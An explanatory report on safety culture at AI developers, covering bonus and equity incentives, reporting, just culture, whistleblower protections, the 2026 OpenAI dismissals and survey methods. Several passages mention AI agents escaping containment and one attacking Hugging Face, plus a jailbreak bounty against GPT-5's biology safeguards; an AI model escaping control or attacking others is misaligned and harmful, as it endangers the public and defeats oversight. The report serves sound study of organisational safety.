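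The pay scheme had the same flaw. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion separately, found that cost accounted for 50% of the refinery's bonus scheme and safety for 10%. In the two years before the explosion, the scheme's only safety measure was the injury rate. Managers could therefore earn the whole safety part without doing anything to prevent explosions, and five times as much by saving money, some of it from maintenance.

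The offshore drilling company Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010 and killed 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. A year later the company told shareholders that, judged by its accident statistics, 2010 had been "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". Safety made up a quarter of the formula for executives' cash bonuses, and the executives received safety bonuses for 2010. After a public outcry, they gave those bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

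A company can calculate such a result honestly because an injury rate counts a death the same as a minor injury. Suppose a company has 20,000 workers who each work 2,000 hours a year, and its injury rate is 0.75 per 200,000 hours. It records 150 injuries in a year. Eleven deaths add about 7% to that count, and preventing a dozen sprained ankles would offset them. Transocean also used a measure of how severe its incidents could have been, and the combined result was still good.

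An AI developer's closest equivalent to the injury rate is probably the share of harmful requests that its model refuses. This share is easy to count, it matters, and engineers can improve it steadily, but it is of very little use in judging whether an agent could break out of its training environment. A developer that based bonuses on this share might report its best safety results in a year when one of its agents attacked another company.

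Bonus committees should be able to override the bonus formula, and should decide in advance which events would make them do so. For example, a serious breach of containment could cancel the safety part of every executive's bonus, regardless of the other measures. The board should make that decision, because the executives would lose money from it.

### Paying people not to report

Paying staff for low incident counts also rewards them for not reporting incidents, which is easier than preventing them. Team prizes add pressure from colleagues not to report. If twelve people each lose $500 because one of them reports a cut hand, that person has cost the others $5,500, and they will probably complain.

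*Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs* (US Government Accountability Office, 2012) found little research on whether incentive programmes discourage workers from reporting injuries, although people who write about safety often present this effect as proven. Only two of the six studies it identified had examined the effect on reporting, and both found no relationship. Experts and industry officials nevertheless told the office that programmes rewarding low injury rates may discourage reporting. They were less worried about programmes that reward particular actions, such as suggesting a safety improvement.

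The office's earlier work makes underreporting plausible. More than a third of the occupational health practitioners surveyed for a 2009 report said they had been pressured to undertreat workers in order to hide or play down injuries. Pay is only one possible source of that pressure. Underreporting is also hard to study because researchers usually count the reports that exist.

AI developers should still avoid bonuses for low incident counts, even though the evidence is mixed. An evaluator who decides that a strange transcript isn't worth logging leaves no trace, whereas a refinery worker's broken arm is hard to hide, so the evaluator has more temptation to underreport and less chance of being caught. The developer would also lose reports of near misses, which it uses to find gaps in its tests. If it wants to offer bonuses for incident handling, it can base them on how quickly managers investigate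 reports and fix the causes. Managers could game that too, by closing investigations early, but the reports would stay on file for an auditor to reopen.

### What equity rewards at an AI developer

At the leading AI companies, shares matter much more than bonuses. Anthropic (2026) priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on 18 November 2026. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, estimates that at this price Anthropic's employees held $232 billion in equity, an average of about $44 million across 5,300 people. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) warns that the average does not show what any particular employee holds. The prospectus gives only totals, employees have to pay to exercise their options, and the figure includes about $85 billion of stock units that required further service.

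The average still gives an idea of the scale. A 1% fall in the share price would cost someone with $44 million in shares about $440,000, roughly a year's basic pay at the company, where Fortune (2026) reported base salaries of more than $400,000. An engineer whose concern delays an important launch could plausibly cause a fall of that size. Few safety bonuses would be large enough to offset the loss, though it would be small compared with what the engineer already has.

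Shareholders also lose money when a company has an accident, so equity gives staff some reason to prevent one. But shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth. If a company valued at $1.5 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, its shareholders would lose no more than if it had caused $1.5 trillion. Equity therefore gives staff a reason to prevent accidents that would lose customers, but little extra reason to prevent a catastrophe.

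Wealth can make people more independent too. Someone with several million dollars in the bank can refuse to sign off a launch, or resign, without worrying about the mortgage. Shares have this effect only if the employee already owns them outright and can sell them. Unvested shares, which the employee earns by staying, have the opposite effect, because anyone who leaves or is dismissed loses them. Fore reports that Anthropic's staff, apart from the founders, could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company's 2026 earnings. Until that second date, many employees had a personal reason to hope that no bad news would arrive.

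The *Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had stopped requiring new staff to work for six months before any of their equity vested. The company reportedly wanted them to take risks without fear of losing their first shares. It was probably thinking more about product ideas than safety objections, but the change helps a new evaluator who disagrees with a launch just as much. When equity vests often and in small amounts, nobody has a very large sum that depends on keeping their job for the next few weeks.

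### What Anthropic's filing says about pay and safety

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before selling shares, describes the company's legal duty to balance profit against its stated public benefit and the interests of people its conduct affects. It also describes a separate-jobs approach at the top of the company, where a Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the outcome, so they shouldn't get richer when the share price rises.

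The arrangement is weaker than it first appears because the founders and employees, who have the most shares, can overrule the trust if they act together, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He also thinks the filing plays down how much the company would sacrifice for safety, perhaps because it was written for investors.

Executive pay at Anthropic seems to depend on things other than safety. *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) describes stock units for the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei, that pay out quarterly over several years as long as they remain at the company. A Reuters article published by KSL, *Exclusive-Anthropic's Amodei made $18 million last year*, adds that some of this year's awards depend on the share offering. Neither article mentions a safety condition on anyone's pay.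 There may still be one, but a company with such a condition would have good reason to advertise it.

Some features of Anthropic's pay should help. All seven founders receive the same pay, so none earns more for running the fastest-growing part of the company. Gerut contrasts this with SpaceX, another signatory of the White House accord, which promised Elon Musk huge share awards for reaching targets that include the company's market value and a colony on Mars. A reward that large for growth alone is close to the high-bonus row of the table above. Anthropic's awards don't single out growth in this way, though they still gain value when the share price rises.

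The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares, though the filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable (Dina, 2026, *Dario Amodei's 80% pledge is 'voluntary, revocable', Anthropic says*). If they keep it, each founder will personally receive only a fifth of the gain from a higher share price. But the rest will go to causes they care about, so an idealistic founder could want a high share price as much as a greedy one does.

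Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. EconoTimes reports that, according to the prospectus, safeguards against model theft delayed Anthropic's frontier training by more than a month. The company accepted this setback, but it was still private then, and protecting a model from thieves also protects the business. A delay that helped only outsiders while staff were waiting to sell their shares would be stronger evidence.

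A board could add a safety condition to share awards by holding back part of each executive's award for three years and cancelling it if an investigation found that the executive had ignored a documented warning. Since 2015, British banks have had to be able to reclaim senior staff's bonuses for at least seven years in cases of serious misconduct or a failure of risk management. US stock exchanges require listed companies to recover executives' incentive pay if it was based on accounts that later proved wrong. That rule doesn't cover safety mistakes or shares that vest simply because an executive stayed at the company.

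### Promotion and credit

AI developers publish very little about how they decide promotions, so outsiders can't tell how much safety work counts. Safety work can be hard for a promotion committee to recognize. For example, one engineer might ship a feature that raises a model's coding score by three points, while another spends the same six months showing that a planned safeguard doesn't work. The team drops the safeguard, so the second engineer has no launch to show the committee.

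A committee can deal with this by asking what each person's work changed, including decisions to drop or delay something. It can invite a reviewer from outside the product team to judge the safety work, since the candidate's manager may have wanted the launch. It should also credit a careful investigation as soon as the work ends, whether or not it found a danger. If engineers get less credit when their doubts about a test prove unfounded, as in the earlier biology example, staff will learn to speak up only when they are already sure.

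Managers' promotions influence what employees think the company rewards more than the annual review form does. Everyone hears who became a vice president, and most people form an opinion about why. If the new vice president is known for having pushed a launch past the evaluators, a safety question on the review form will do little to convince employees that the company rewards safety.

Many safety researchers care about publishing, working with good colleagues and having enough computing power for serious experiments. A company that promotes them but gives them only the chips left over from product work is failing to reward them with things they value. The company also needs to consider what each safety project is for. Getting models to follow instructions improves products, so a company can expand that work, call the whole budget safety research and neglect subjects that no customer would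 pay for.

Developers commonly reward outsiders for finding hazards. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first outside tester who could find a single prompt that got GPT-5 past its biology safeguards on all ten test questions. A bounty like this pays for a specific result that the company can check, which avoids much of the measurement problem. Bounties work less well for employees, who could leave a flaw in a system for a friend to discover, or save up small discoveries and report them one at a time. Bounties also favour hazards that are easy to demonstrate over vague but important worries. A developer could limit internal bounties to flaws in other teams' work and base each payment on the harm the flaw could have caused.

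Public recognition costs less and can work well. In *Managing the Unexpected*, Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe describe a seaman on the US aircraft carrier Carl Vinson who reported losing a tool on the deck, where an engine could have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day the seaman received a commendation at a formal ceremony on deck. Everyone watching could see that the officers valued the report, even though the seaman had made the mistake and reporting it had disrupted the whole ship's work. This is only one story from an organisation with a strong tradition of discipline, and nobody measured whether reports increased afterwards.

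### Comparing the designs

The EU's Code of Practice lists incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking among its signs of a healthy risk culture, but it leaves their design to the company. There is no good evidence from AI developers for any of the available designs. The most defensible combination is probably modest rewards for capability, pay for evaluators that doesn't depend on launches, and a board that can cancel executives' awards after a serious failure. A developer whose staff own tens of millions of dollars in shares should expect even this to have only a limited effect.

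| Design | What it pays for | How people can game it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower capability bonus or fixed salary | Attendance and general performance | Coasting, or chasing prestige and promotion instead | Multitask theory; some support from Chinese factories |
| Bonus for few incidents | Low counts | Not reporting; working on minor hazards only | BP and Transocean show how the measure misleads; research on reporting is thin and mixed |
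| Bonus for safety milestones | Planned safety work | Choosing easy milestones; grading oneself generously | Microsoft reported progress, but its cause is unclear |
| Safety as a condition of any bonus | A minimum of safety work | Doing exactly the minimum; closing actions without fixing anything | Works in the model if someone can check the minimum |
| Separate pay for evaluators and monitors | Independent judgement | Raising trivial objections to look useful | An established principle in banking; untested at AI developers |
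| Shares that vest with time | Staying, and a higher share price | Keeping quiet until the next vesting or sale date | Anthropic shows the scale; nobody has measured the effect on safety decisions |
| Awards that the board can cancel later | Avoiding failures that come to light | Avoiding written warnings, so that nobody can prove a manager knew | British banking rules; no known case at an AI developer |
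| Credit or bounties for finding hazards | Specific discoveries | Planting flaws, or splitting one discovery into several | Software companies use bounties widely; evidence on employees is mostly anecdotal |

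## Whether staff can raise concerns

A bounty or a commendation rewards only people who have already spoken up. Many people with a concern never report it, so the company can't act on it.

### What a person weighs before speaking

An employee who notices a problem has to guess whether anyone will act on a warning and what they could lose by giving one. They could lose a promotion, their job, unvested shares or their standing among colleagues, who may listen less to an engineer known for false alarms.

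Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator thinks a warning has a 10% chance of changing a launch decision and a 2% chance of ending their job. Losing the job would cost them $3 million in unvested shares, so the expected cost of speaking up is $60,000. Speaking up is then worth it to the evaluator only if they would give up at least $600,000 of their own money to change the decision. If managers acted on half of all warnings, that minimum would fall to $120,000. If better protection cut the risk of dismissal to 0.5% instead, it would fall to $150,000. With both changes, it would be $30,000.

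Few people do this calculation, and many probably give the risk to their own money more weight than it assumes. But it suggests why an anonymous hotline achieves little if managers ignore the reports.

### How common silence is

In October 2026 Movchan Agency, a marketing firm, released a survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% said they feared an industry blacklist and 40% said they feared losing equity or vesting.

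This survey is weak evidence about the leading developers. The marketing agency behind it benefits from a striking number, and "AI workers" could include people who add chatbots to shopping sites. To rely on the 82%, a reader would need to know how many people answered, how the agency found them and how many worked at a company that trains frontier models. The question also covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so someone who once let an inflated sales claim pass would count towards the headline figure about safety.

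Researchers have found similar figures in other industries. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and 85% recalled at least one time they felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. Because almost anyone who has worked for a few years has kept quiet once, a better survey would ask staff at named AI developers about their most recent safety concern, whether they raised it, and what happened next. No such survey seems to be public.

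### Psychological safety

Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can take risks with each other, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a plan, without being humiliated or punished. Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, came to the idea through a result that looked wrong.

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Edmondson studied eight units in two hospitals. Investigators spent six months counting medication errors, using patients' charts and conversations with staff, and found rates ranging from roughly 2 to 24 errors per 1,000 patient-days. Edmondson also surveyed the units about their leadership and teamwork. The best-led units had the most errors, although she had expected them to have the fewest.

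Edmondson suspected that investigators found more errors in units with good leaders because nurses there talked about errors more freely, not because those units were more careless. A second researcher, who knew neither the error counts nor the survey scores, observed the units and ranked them by openness. The ranking closely matched the error counts. In the units with few recorded errors, nurses expected blame. But nobody knew how many errors each unit had actually made, so Edmondson couldn't tell whether the open units were also safer for patients.

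In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), Edmondson surveyed more than 400 members of 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer, asking, for example, whether their team held mistakes against people. Managers who received the teams' work rated how well each team performed. Teams with more psychological safety did more to learn, by asking for feedback and discussing errors, and teams that learned more performed better. Confidence in the team's abilities didn't predict learning once Edmondson took psychological safety into account. All the teams worked for one company, and doing well may itself make a team feel safe.

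Research leads who make it easier to speak up will probably log more problems than other leads, at least at first. An AI developer that holds a high count against them will penalise its better managers. The same mistake matters when the developer measures its culture.

Psychological safety within a team is also not enough, because an evaluator can trust every teammate and still expect trouble when the report reaches an executive or the legal department.

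### Where just culture draws the line

People are more willing to report their own mistakes if they know in advance which ones the company will punish. In a just culture, the company punishes reckless acts but not honest mistakes or reports. The EU's 2014 regulation on reporting aviation incidents protects people whose actions were in keeping with their training and experience, but this protection doesn't cover gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

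Suppose an AI developer requires a two-hour containment check before each training run. An engineer who mistypes a network setting and so lets an agent reach the internet has made an honest mistake, and the company should make the setting harder to mistype. An engineer who skips the check because everyone on the team does has taken a risk that had come to seem normal. The company should retrain the team and find out why the check takes two hours. An engineer who switches off a monitor to meet a deadline, knowing that an agent escaped the week before, has been reckless, and the company should punish that even if the run causes no harm.

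The psychologist James Reason recommended asking, when someone makes a mistake, whether a colleague with the same training would have done the same in that situation. If so, punishing that person mostly teaches the others to hide their mistakes. The severity of the outcome shouldn't affect the answer, although this is hard to stick to after a serious accident.

Sidney Dekker, who studies accidents, argues that who draws the line between acceptable and reckless conduct matters more than where it is drawn. If an engineer breaks a rule to meet an impossible deadline, the research head who set the deadline is a poor judge of whether the engineer was reckless. An AI developer should give that decision to someone outside the engineer's reporting line.

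### How aviation handles reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood what an approach clearance allowed. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, started a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were wary of confessing to the body that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, took over the reports. NASA still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, with money from the FAA. An AI company could copy most of its steps:

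| Step | In US aviation | In an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others report to NASA, online or by post | A route that bypasses the reporter's managers |
| Acknowledgement | NASA returns the slip with the reporter's name and a date stamp, as proof of filing | A reply within a day from the person handling the report |
| Independent triage | At least two analysts with aviation experience read the report and can call with questions | Technical staff with no stake in the launch judge how urgent it is |
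| Decision | NASA alerts whoever can fix the problem, but can't give orders | A named person acts by a set date or refuses in writing |
| Feedback | NASA publishes reports without names, and a monthly newsletter | The reporter hears what changed and can appeal to the board |
| Protection | NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA waives some penalties | Someone independent checks a year later whether the reporter's pay or duties suffered |

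The FAA's immunity rule gives pilots limited protection. If a pilot breaks a rule, the FAA will not fine them or suspend their licence as long as they report the violation to NASA within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the FAA hasn't found them in violation during the previous five years. The immunity doesn't cover crimes, accidents or cases that reveal a lack of competence. Even when it applies, the FAA can still put the violation on record.

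Some pilots therefore file reports mainly as insurance, and because reporting is voluntary, NASA can't use the number of reports to work out how often a problem occurs. Removing names works better in an industry with hundreds of thousands of pilots than in an AI company. If three people ran a biology test, their head of research can guess who complained about it. An outside body could help by receiving reports from every developer and passing on the lessons without naming the company. It could also prevent a repeat of what happened to TWA, when a competitor already had the warning.

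### What protects AI staff now

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and put nearly $2 million at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). This was 85% of his family's net worth (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI: Exodus*).

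After press coverage, OpenAI said it would release former staff from the agreements. Jacob Hilton, one of the 13 current and former AI company employees who signed an open letter that June asking for a "right to warn", credited OpenAI for the change. But he added that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that OpenAI responded to the letter by pointing to its anonymous "integrity hotline".

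In its October 2024 scaling policy, Anthropic promised to provide an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy and not to use non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. Reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer go to the board.

California has since written some of these promises into SB 53, its frontier AI law. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for AI company staff, explains the protections. Developers may not retaliate against employees responsible for assessing or managing risk for reporting a concern if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Those employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. Large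 developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update the person who made the report every month, which is too infrequent to help much with a concern about next week's launch.

The law has gaps in both the risks and the employees it covers. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, object that a risk counts as catastrophic only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An employee who had foreseen the attack on Hugging Face might not have met that standard. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. For example, a product engineer who comes across a danger may not count as someone responsible for managing risk.

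That engineer may have another route under California's general whistleblower law, which protects every employee in the state who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government or to someone at the company who can investigate. SB 53 makes a large developer's published safety framework binding, so Kodama and Chen say staff can also report breaches of it. Staff can therefore safely report more when their company's framework is specific.

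In Europe, companies that signed the Code of Practice promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about serious risks, if the person has reasonable grounds to believe it. They must also remind workers of their whistleblower policy every year. Since August 2026, under the timetable Kodama and Chen describe, staff whose contracts fall under EU law have been able to use the EU's Whistleblowing Directive to enforce protection against retaliation, but researchers on American contracts have only the companies' promise.

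From 1 January 2027, a frontier AI law that Illinois enacted in July 2026 will require confidential reporting channels and protect whistleblowers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). In Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger, even if it is neither illegal nor catastrophic. Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Both were still proposals in August. Federal action could also weaken the protections staff have now, because a separate bipartisan draft would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

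The California and EU protections cover reports to authorities or within the company. None of them clearly covers an employee who takes a concern to an independent evaluator such as METR. The dispute at OpenAI that autumn centred on that kind of conversation.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had both worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its work on safety cases. In a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

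A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied leaking a story about the company's newest models to the press and denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They also described what each of them had been doing:

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's request. The letter describes internal policies as still "being developed in real time" during that work. Korbak says OpenAI gave the reason for the dismissal only verbally, and that it was the way he had communicated with METR.
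- Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable to monitors. The letter says that board members and executives knew about this work, and that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Balesni was told that he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations, according to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article written with two co-authors.
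- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni wrote that the three had been "fired for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". OpenAI denied this. A research leader praised the three in an internal memo and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." A spokesperson alleged a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the company did not answer a reporter's questions about which policies the three were alleged to have broken. As of 11 October, Bot Mutiny had found no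 report of an outside review.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Outspokenness alone seems an unlikely reason. By the researchers' own count, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition calling on developers to pace the frontier, and on 11 September Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy" to be allowed to say so. The narrower claim that the company punished them for working too closely with outside safety groups fits better with what Korbak and Balesni say they were told, but it doesn't obviously explain Wang's dismissal. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish for legal or privacy reasons, but it could show that evidence to an independent reviewer.

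Earlier cases have the same problem. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, accusing him of a leak after he shared a document with outside researchers. He says the company told him that it fired him rather than just warning him because of a memo he had sent to the board about weak security (Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* recounts the case). In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had opposed a product launch. It said the reason was sexual discrimination against a colleague, which she denies.

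Even when a run of such cases looks like retaliation, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is. A company that wants to get rid of a critic can search that critic's records until it finds a violation. But people who are worried about safety also collect documents and ask outsiders for advice, so they have more chances to break rules on information.

Staff don't know which explanation is true, and if they can't tell what the three did wrong, the sensible response is to avoid anything similar, including conversations OpenAI wants them to have. The researchers wrote that former colleagues were already afraid to speak. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to cut METR's access. That hasn't happened so far, as METR is among the embedded assessors OpenAI announced in November.

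### Separating secrecy from silence

An AI company has good reasons for secrecy. Thieves want its model weights, a description of a gap in containment could help an attacker, and the answers to a test of biological weapons knowledge are dangerous. But a warning without details is easy to dismiss, so the employees with the most serious concerns have the most reason to share sensitive material. A company can also call information sensitive just because it is embarrassing, especially when preparing to sell shares.

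The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A workable procedure would start by sorting information, before any dispute arises, by how freely staff may share it. The procedure might bar staff from ever sending out model weights or working attack code, but let them give named evaluators test results and transcripts under a signed agreement. Staff could always tell those evaluators, a regulator or the board that they have a serious concern, without asking permission.

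For anything in between, a designated officer would answer questions in writing within a working day, and an employee who followed the answer would be safe from punishment. Evaluators should also have their own access to models and records, so they don't depend on what one helpful employee chooses to send them.

If the company suspects a breach, it can cut off the employee's access the same day and keep paying them while someone outside their reporting line investigates. When the employee has raised safety concerns or works with evaluators, a board committee or outside lawyer would review the evidence before any dismissal became final. In Wang's case, the reviewer could check the email logs and the requests to IT. If these matched her account, a company with a just culture would treat the incident as an honest mistake that she reported promptly. For Korbak and Balesni, the reviewer would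 compare what they sent with what their managers had approved and with the rules in force that week.

This review would take longer than dismissing someone immediately, and a person who had leaked secrets would collect a few more weeks' salary. Some employees might also raise a concern just before an investigation to protect themselves. The same limit could apply here as in aviation, where reporting a problem to NASA doesn't excuse a deliberate violation. The reviewer would need to ask whether the company would have dismissed someone who had done the same thing but never raised a concern.

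## How a safety culture is measured

A company that has just dismissed three safety researchers should want to know whether its remaining staff have stopped raising concerns. If it surveyed them a month before the dismissals, it can repeat the questions and compare the answers. Otherwise it has to rely on managers' impressions, and frightened employees are unlikely to tell their managers that they are holding back.

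No single method captures a whole safety culture. Surveys measure climate, interviews and observation get closer to the underlying assumptions, and records show what managers decided.

### Asking the staff

Zohar and Luria (2005) survey workers about the priorities managers act on, because asking whether safety is important at the company mostly shows whether staff have heard of the policy. They ask factory workers, for example, whether top management considers safety when it sets production schedules, and whether their own supervisor still insists on the safety rules when work falls behind.

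An AI developer could ask staff to rate statements like these from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- My manager would move a launch date to rerun a doubtful safety test.
- When I report a problem, somebody tells me what happened to it.
- The people who approve launches see our test results as we wrote them.
- My manager treats people fairly when their concern delays a launch and turns out to be unfounded.

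Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, developed a widely used safety culture survey after a runway collision in Milan in 2001 and a mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. *Learning Curve* (Kirwan, Reader and colleagues, 2019) describes how it works. Staff rate about 55 statements on a five-point scale, covering up to 11 subjects such as management's commitment to safety, just culture, fatigue and speaking up. The answers go straight to an outside party, typically a university, and neither Eurocontrol nor the employer sees the raw data. The survey team then holds workshops with groups of people who do similar work and asks them to explain the results. Some employers consider these workshops the most valuable part.

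The whole process takes six months to a year, and an AI developer might release several models in that time. The developer would also have to rewrite many of the questions. When Kirwan and colleagues tried the survey on aircraft designers at Airbus, they had to adapt it considerably because it was written for people who run daily operations. Fewer designers answered than the researchers had hoped, probably because large companies send their staff many messages and surveys.

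The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has struggled with response rates too. *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024), a report by the US National Academies, says that only 30% of the agency's aviation safety staff answered a general survey of workplace culture in 2022. Some found it long and couldn't see how it related to their work. The next year the agency prepared more than 80 questions about safety but gave each person a random 20, which took less than eight minutes on average. The response rate rose to 37%, still well below the 70% or more that the US nuclear regulator gets.

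A low response rate matters because the people who don't answer may be the ones with the most to report. Suppose 37% of staff respond, and 80% of them feel comfortable raising concerns. If only half of the others do, the true company-wide figure is 61%. A developer should report the response rate next to every score, and if almost nobody in a team has answered, it should find out why.

### From individual answers to a team's score

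A team's average describes a shared view only if its members roughly agree. Researchers usually check this by comparing the variance of the answers, a measure of how far they spread around the average, with the variance they would expect if people answered at random. On a five-point scale, with each answer equally likely, random answers have a variance of 2. If s² is the variance of the team's actual answers, agreement is:

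r = 1 − s²/2

If everyone gives the same answer, the variance (s²) is 0 and agreement is 1. A variance of 0.5 gives an agreement of 0.75, and a variance of 2 gives 0. Researchers commonly want agreement of at least 0.7 before they treat the average as the team's shared view.

The formula overstates agreement, because people who answer carelessly tend to choose the agreeable end of the scale rather than choosing evenly. If they picked the answers from 1 to 5 with probabilities of 5%, 15%, 20%, 35% and 25%, the variance would be 1.34, not 2. The team with a variance of 0.5 would then have an agreement of 0.63, below the usual cut-off.

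In the following invented example, six teams of ten people rate the statement about moving a launch date to rerun a doubtful test.

| Group | People | Average | Variance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of five research and product teams | 10 | 4.2 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Evaluation team | 10 | 2.1 | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Whole company | 60 | 3.85 | 0.98 | 0.51 |

The evaluators firmly agree with each other that the two managers who run their team would not move a launch date, although both managers answered 5 and the company's average of 3.85 looks good. The evaluators are the people most likely to know, since they run the tests, while the other 50 may never have needed a test rerun.

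In this company, the low overall agreement of 0.51 is a sign that something is wrong. In a company with 39 satisfied teams and the same evaluation team, the average would rise to 4.15 and agreement to 0.77, which is above the cut-off and would no longer signal a problem. A large developer therefore has to look at each team separately and compare each team's answers with those of its managers.

If the developer copied the FAA and gave each person a random quarter of the survey questions, a team of ten would supply only two or three answers to each one. That is enough to judge the company when all teams' answers are combined, but not to judge a single team, so everybody should get the same few core questions.

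Answers are also hard to keep anonymous in small teams. Survey organisations often don't report results for groups of fewer than about five people, and the group that tests a model for dangerous biological knowledge might have three. An outsider could interview these people and report only the general findings.

Kirwan and colleagues found that results from one part of a company may not apply to the rest. At the Dutch airline KLM, which received about 11,000 replies, results could differ considerably between divisions. The results from Airbus's designers were positive but covered only about 2,000 of its 70,000 employees. If an AI developer announces a good score for its safety staff, readers should also ask how the people who set launch dates scored.

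### Interviews, observation and documents

For nuclear power, the IAEA lists ten traits of a good safety culture, including leaders who show their commitment in their decisions, staff who feel free to raise concerns, and a questioning attitude. Its assessment guidance is to combine questionnaires with interviews, focus groups, observation and document reviews. Assessors describe the culture they find before comparing it with the ideal, so they are less likely to notice only the traits on the list.

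The National Academies' report repeats an earlier judgment that survey metrics are "the least important aspect of culture assessment and change". In this view, a survey is useful mainly because it starts a conversation.

Suppose 85% of a developer's staff agree that they can challenge a launch decision. An observer sits in on six launch meetings and hears no challenge, and the minutes of the previous twenty record none. All 26 launches may have been fine, or staff may never have tested their belief that they could object. In interviews, the assessor can ask people about the last time they had a doubt and what they did about it. Each method has weaknesses. For example, people may behave better when observed, and minutes may leave out the arguments.

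ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, has an assessment tool for national aviation authorities with matching questions for managers and staff. The interviewer asks managers how they show their commitment to safety, asks staff how managers show it, and asks both for examples. Another pair of questions covers whether staff have had to deviate from procedures. The interviewer grades each answer as low, medium or high using written descriptions. For the question of what prompts safety improvements, the grade is low if the authority usually acts only after a serious event or a regulator's demand, and high if it acts on risks in advance.

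ICAO advises against assessing safety culture during major changes. Kirwan and colleagues are less worried, because KLM ran its survey towards the end of a large reorganisation and found the results timely. Their view suits AI developers better, since a developer that waited for a quiet period might never run a survey.

### Maturity ladders

ICAO's three grades are a short maturity ladder, a scale that describes a culture at each stage from worst to best. The sociologist Ron Westrum sorted organisations into three types by how they handle information. In a pathological organisation, leaders punish people who bring bad news. In a bureaucratic one, leaders tend to neglect these people. In a generative one, leaders train people to bring bad news and then investigate what they report. The psychologist Patrick Hudson, who worked with oil companies, used five steps much like those in *Frontier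 AI Auditing*, but called the middle one calculative. A calculative company has procedures and statistics for everything and believes that these keep it safe.

Software researchers have turned Westrum's types of culture into a short questionnaire. In *Accelerate* (2018), Nicole Forsgren and colleagues report that teams with more generative cultures delivered software faster and more reliably. Both culture and performance were self-reported, so the study can't show that one caused the other.

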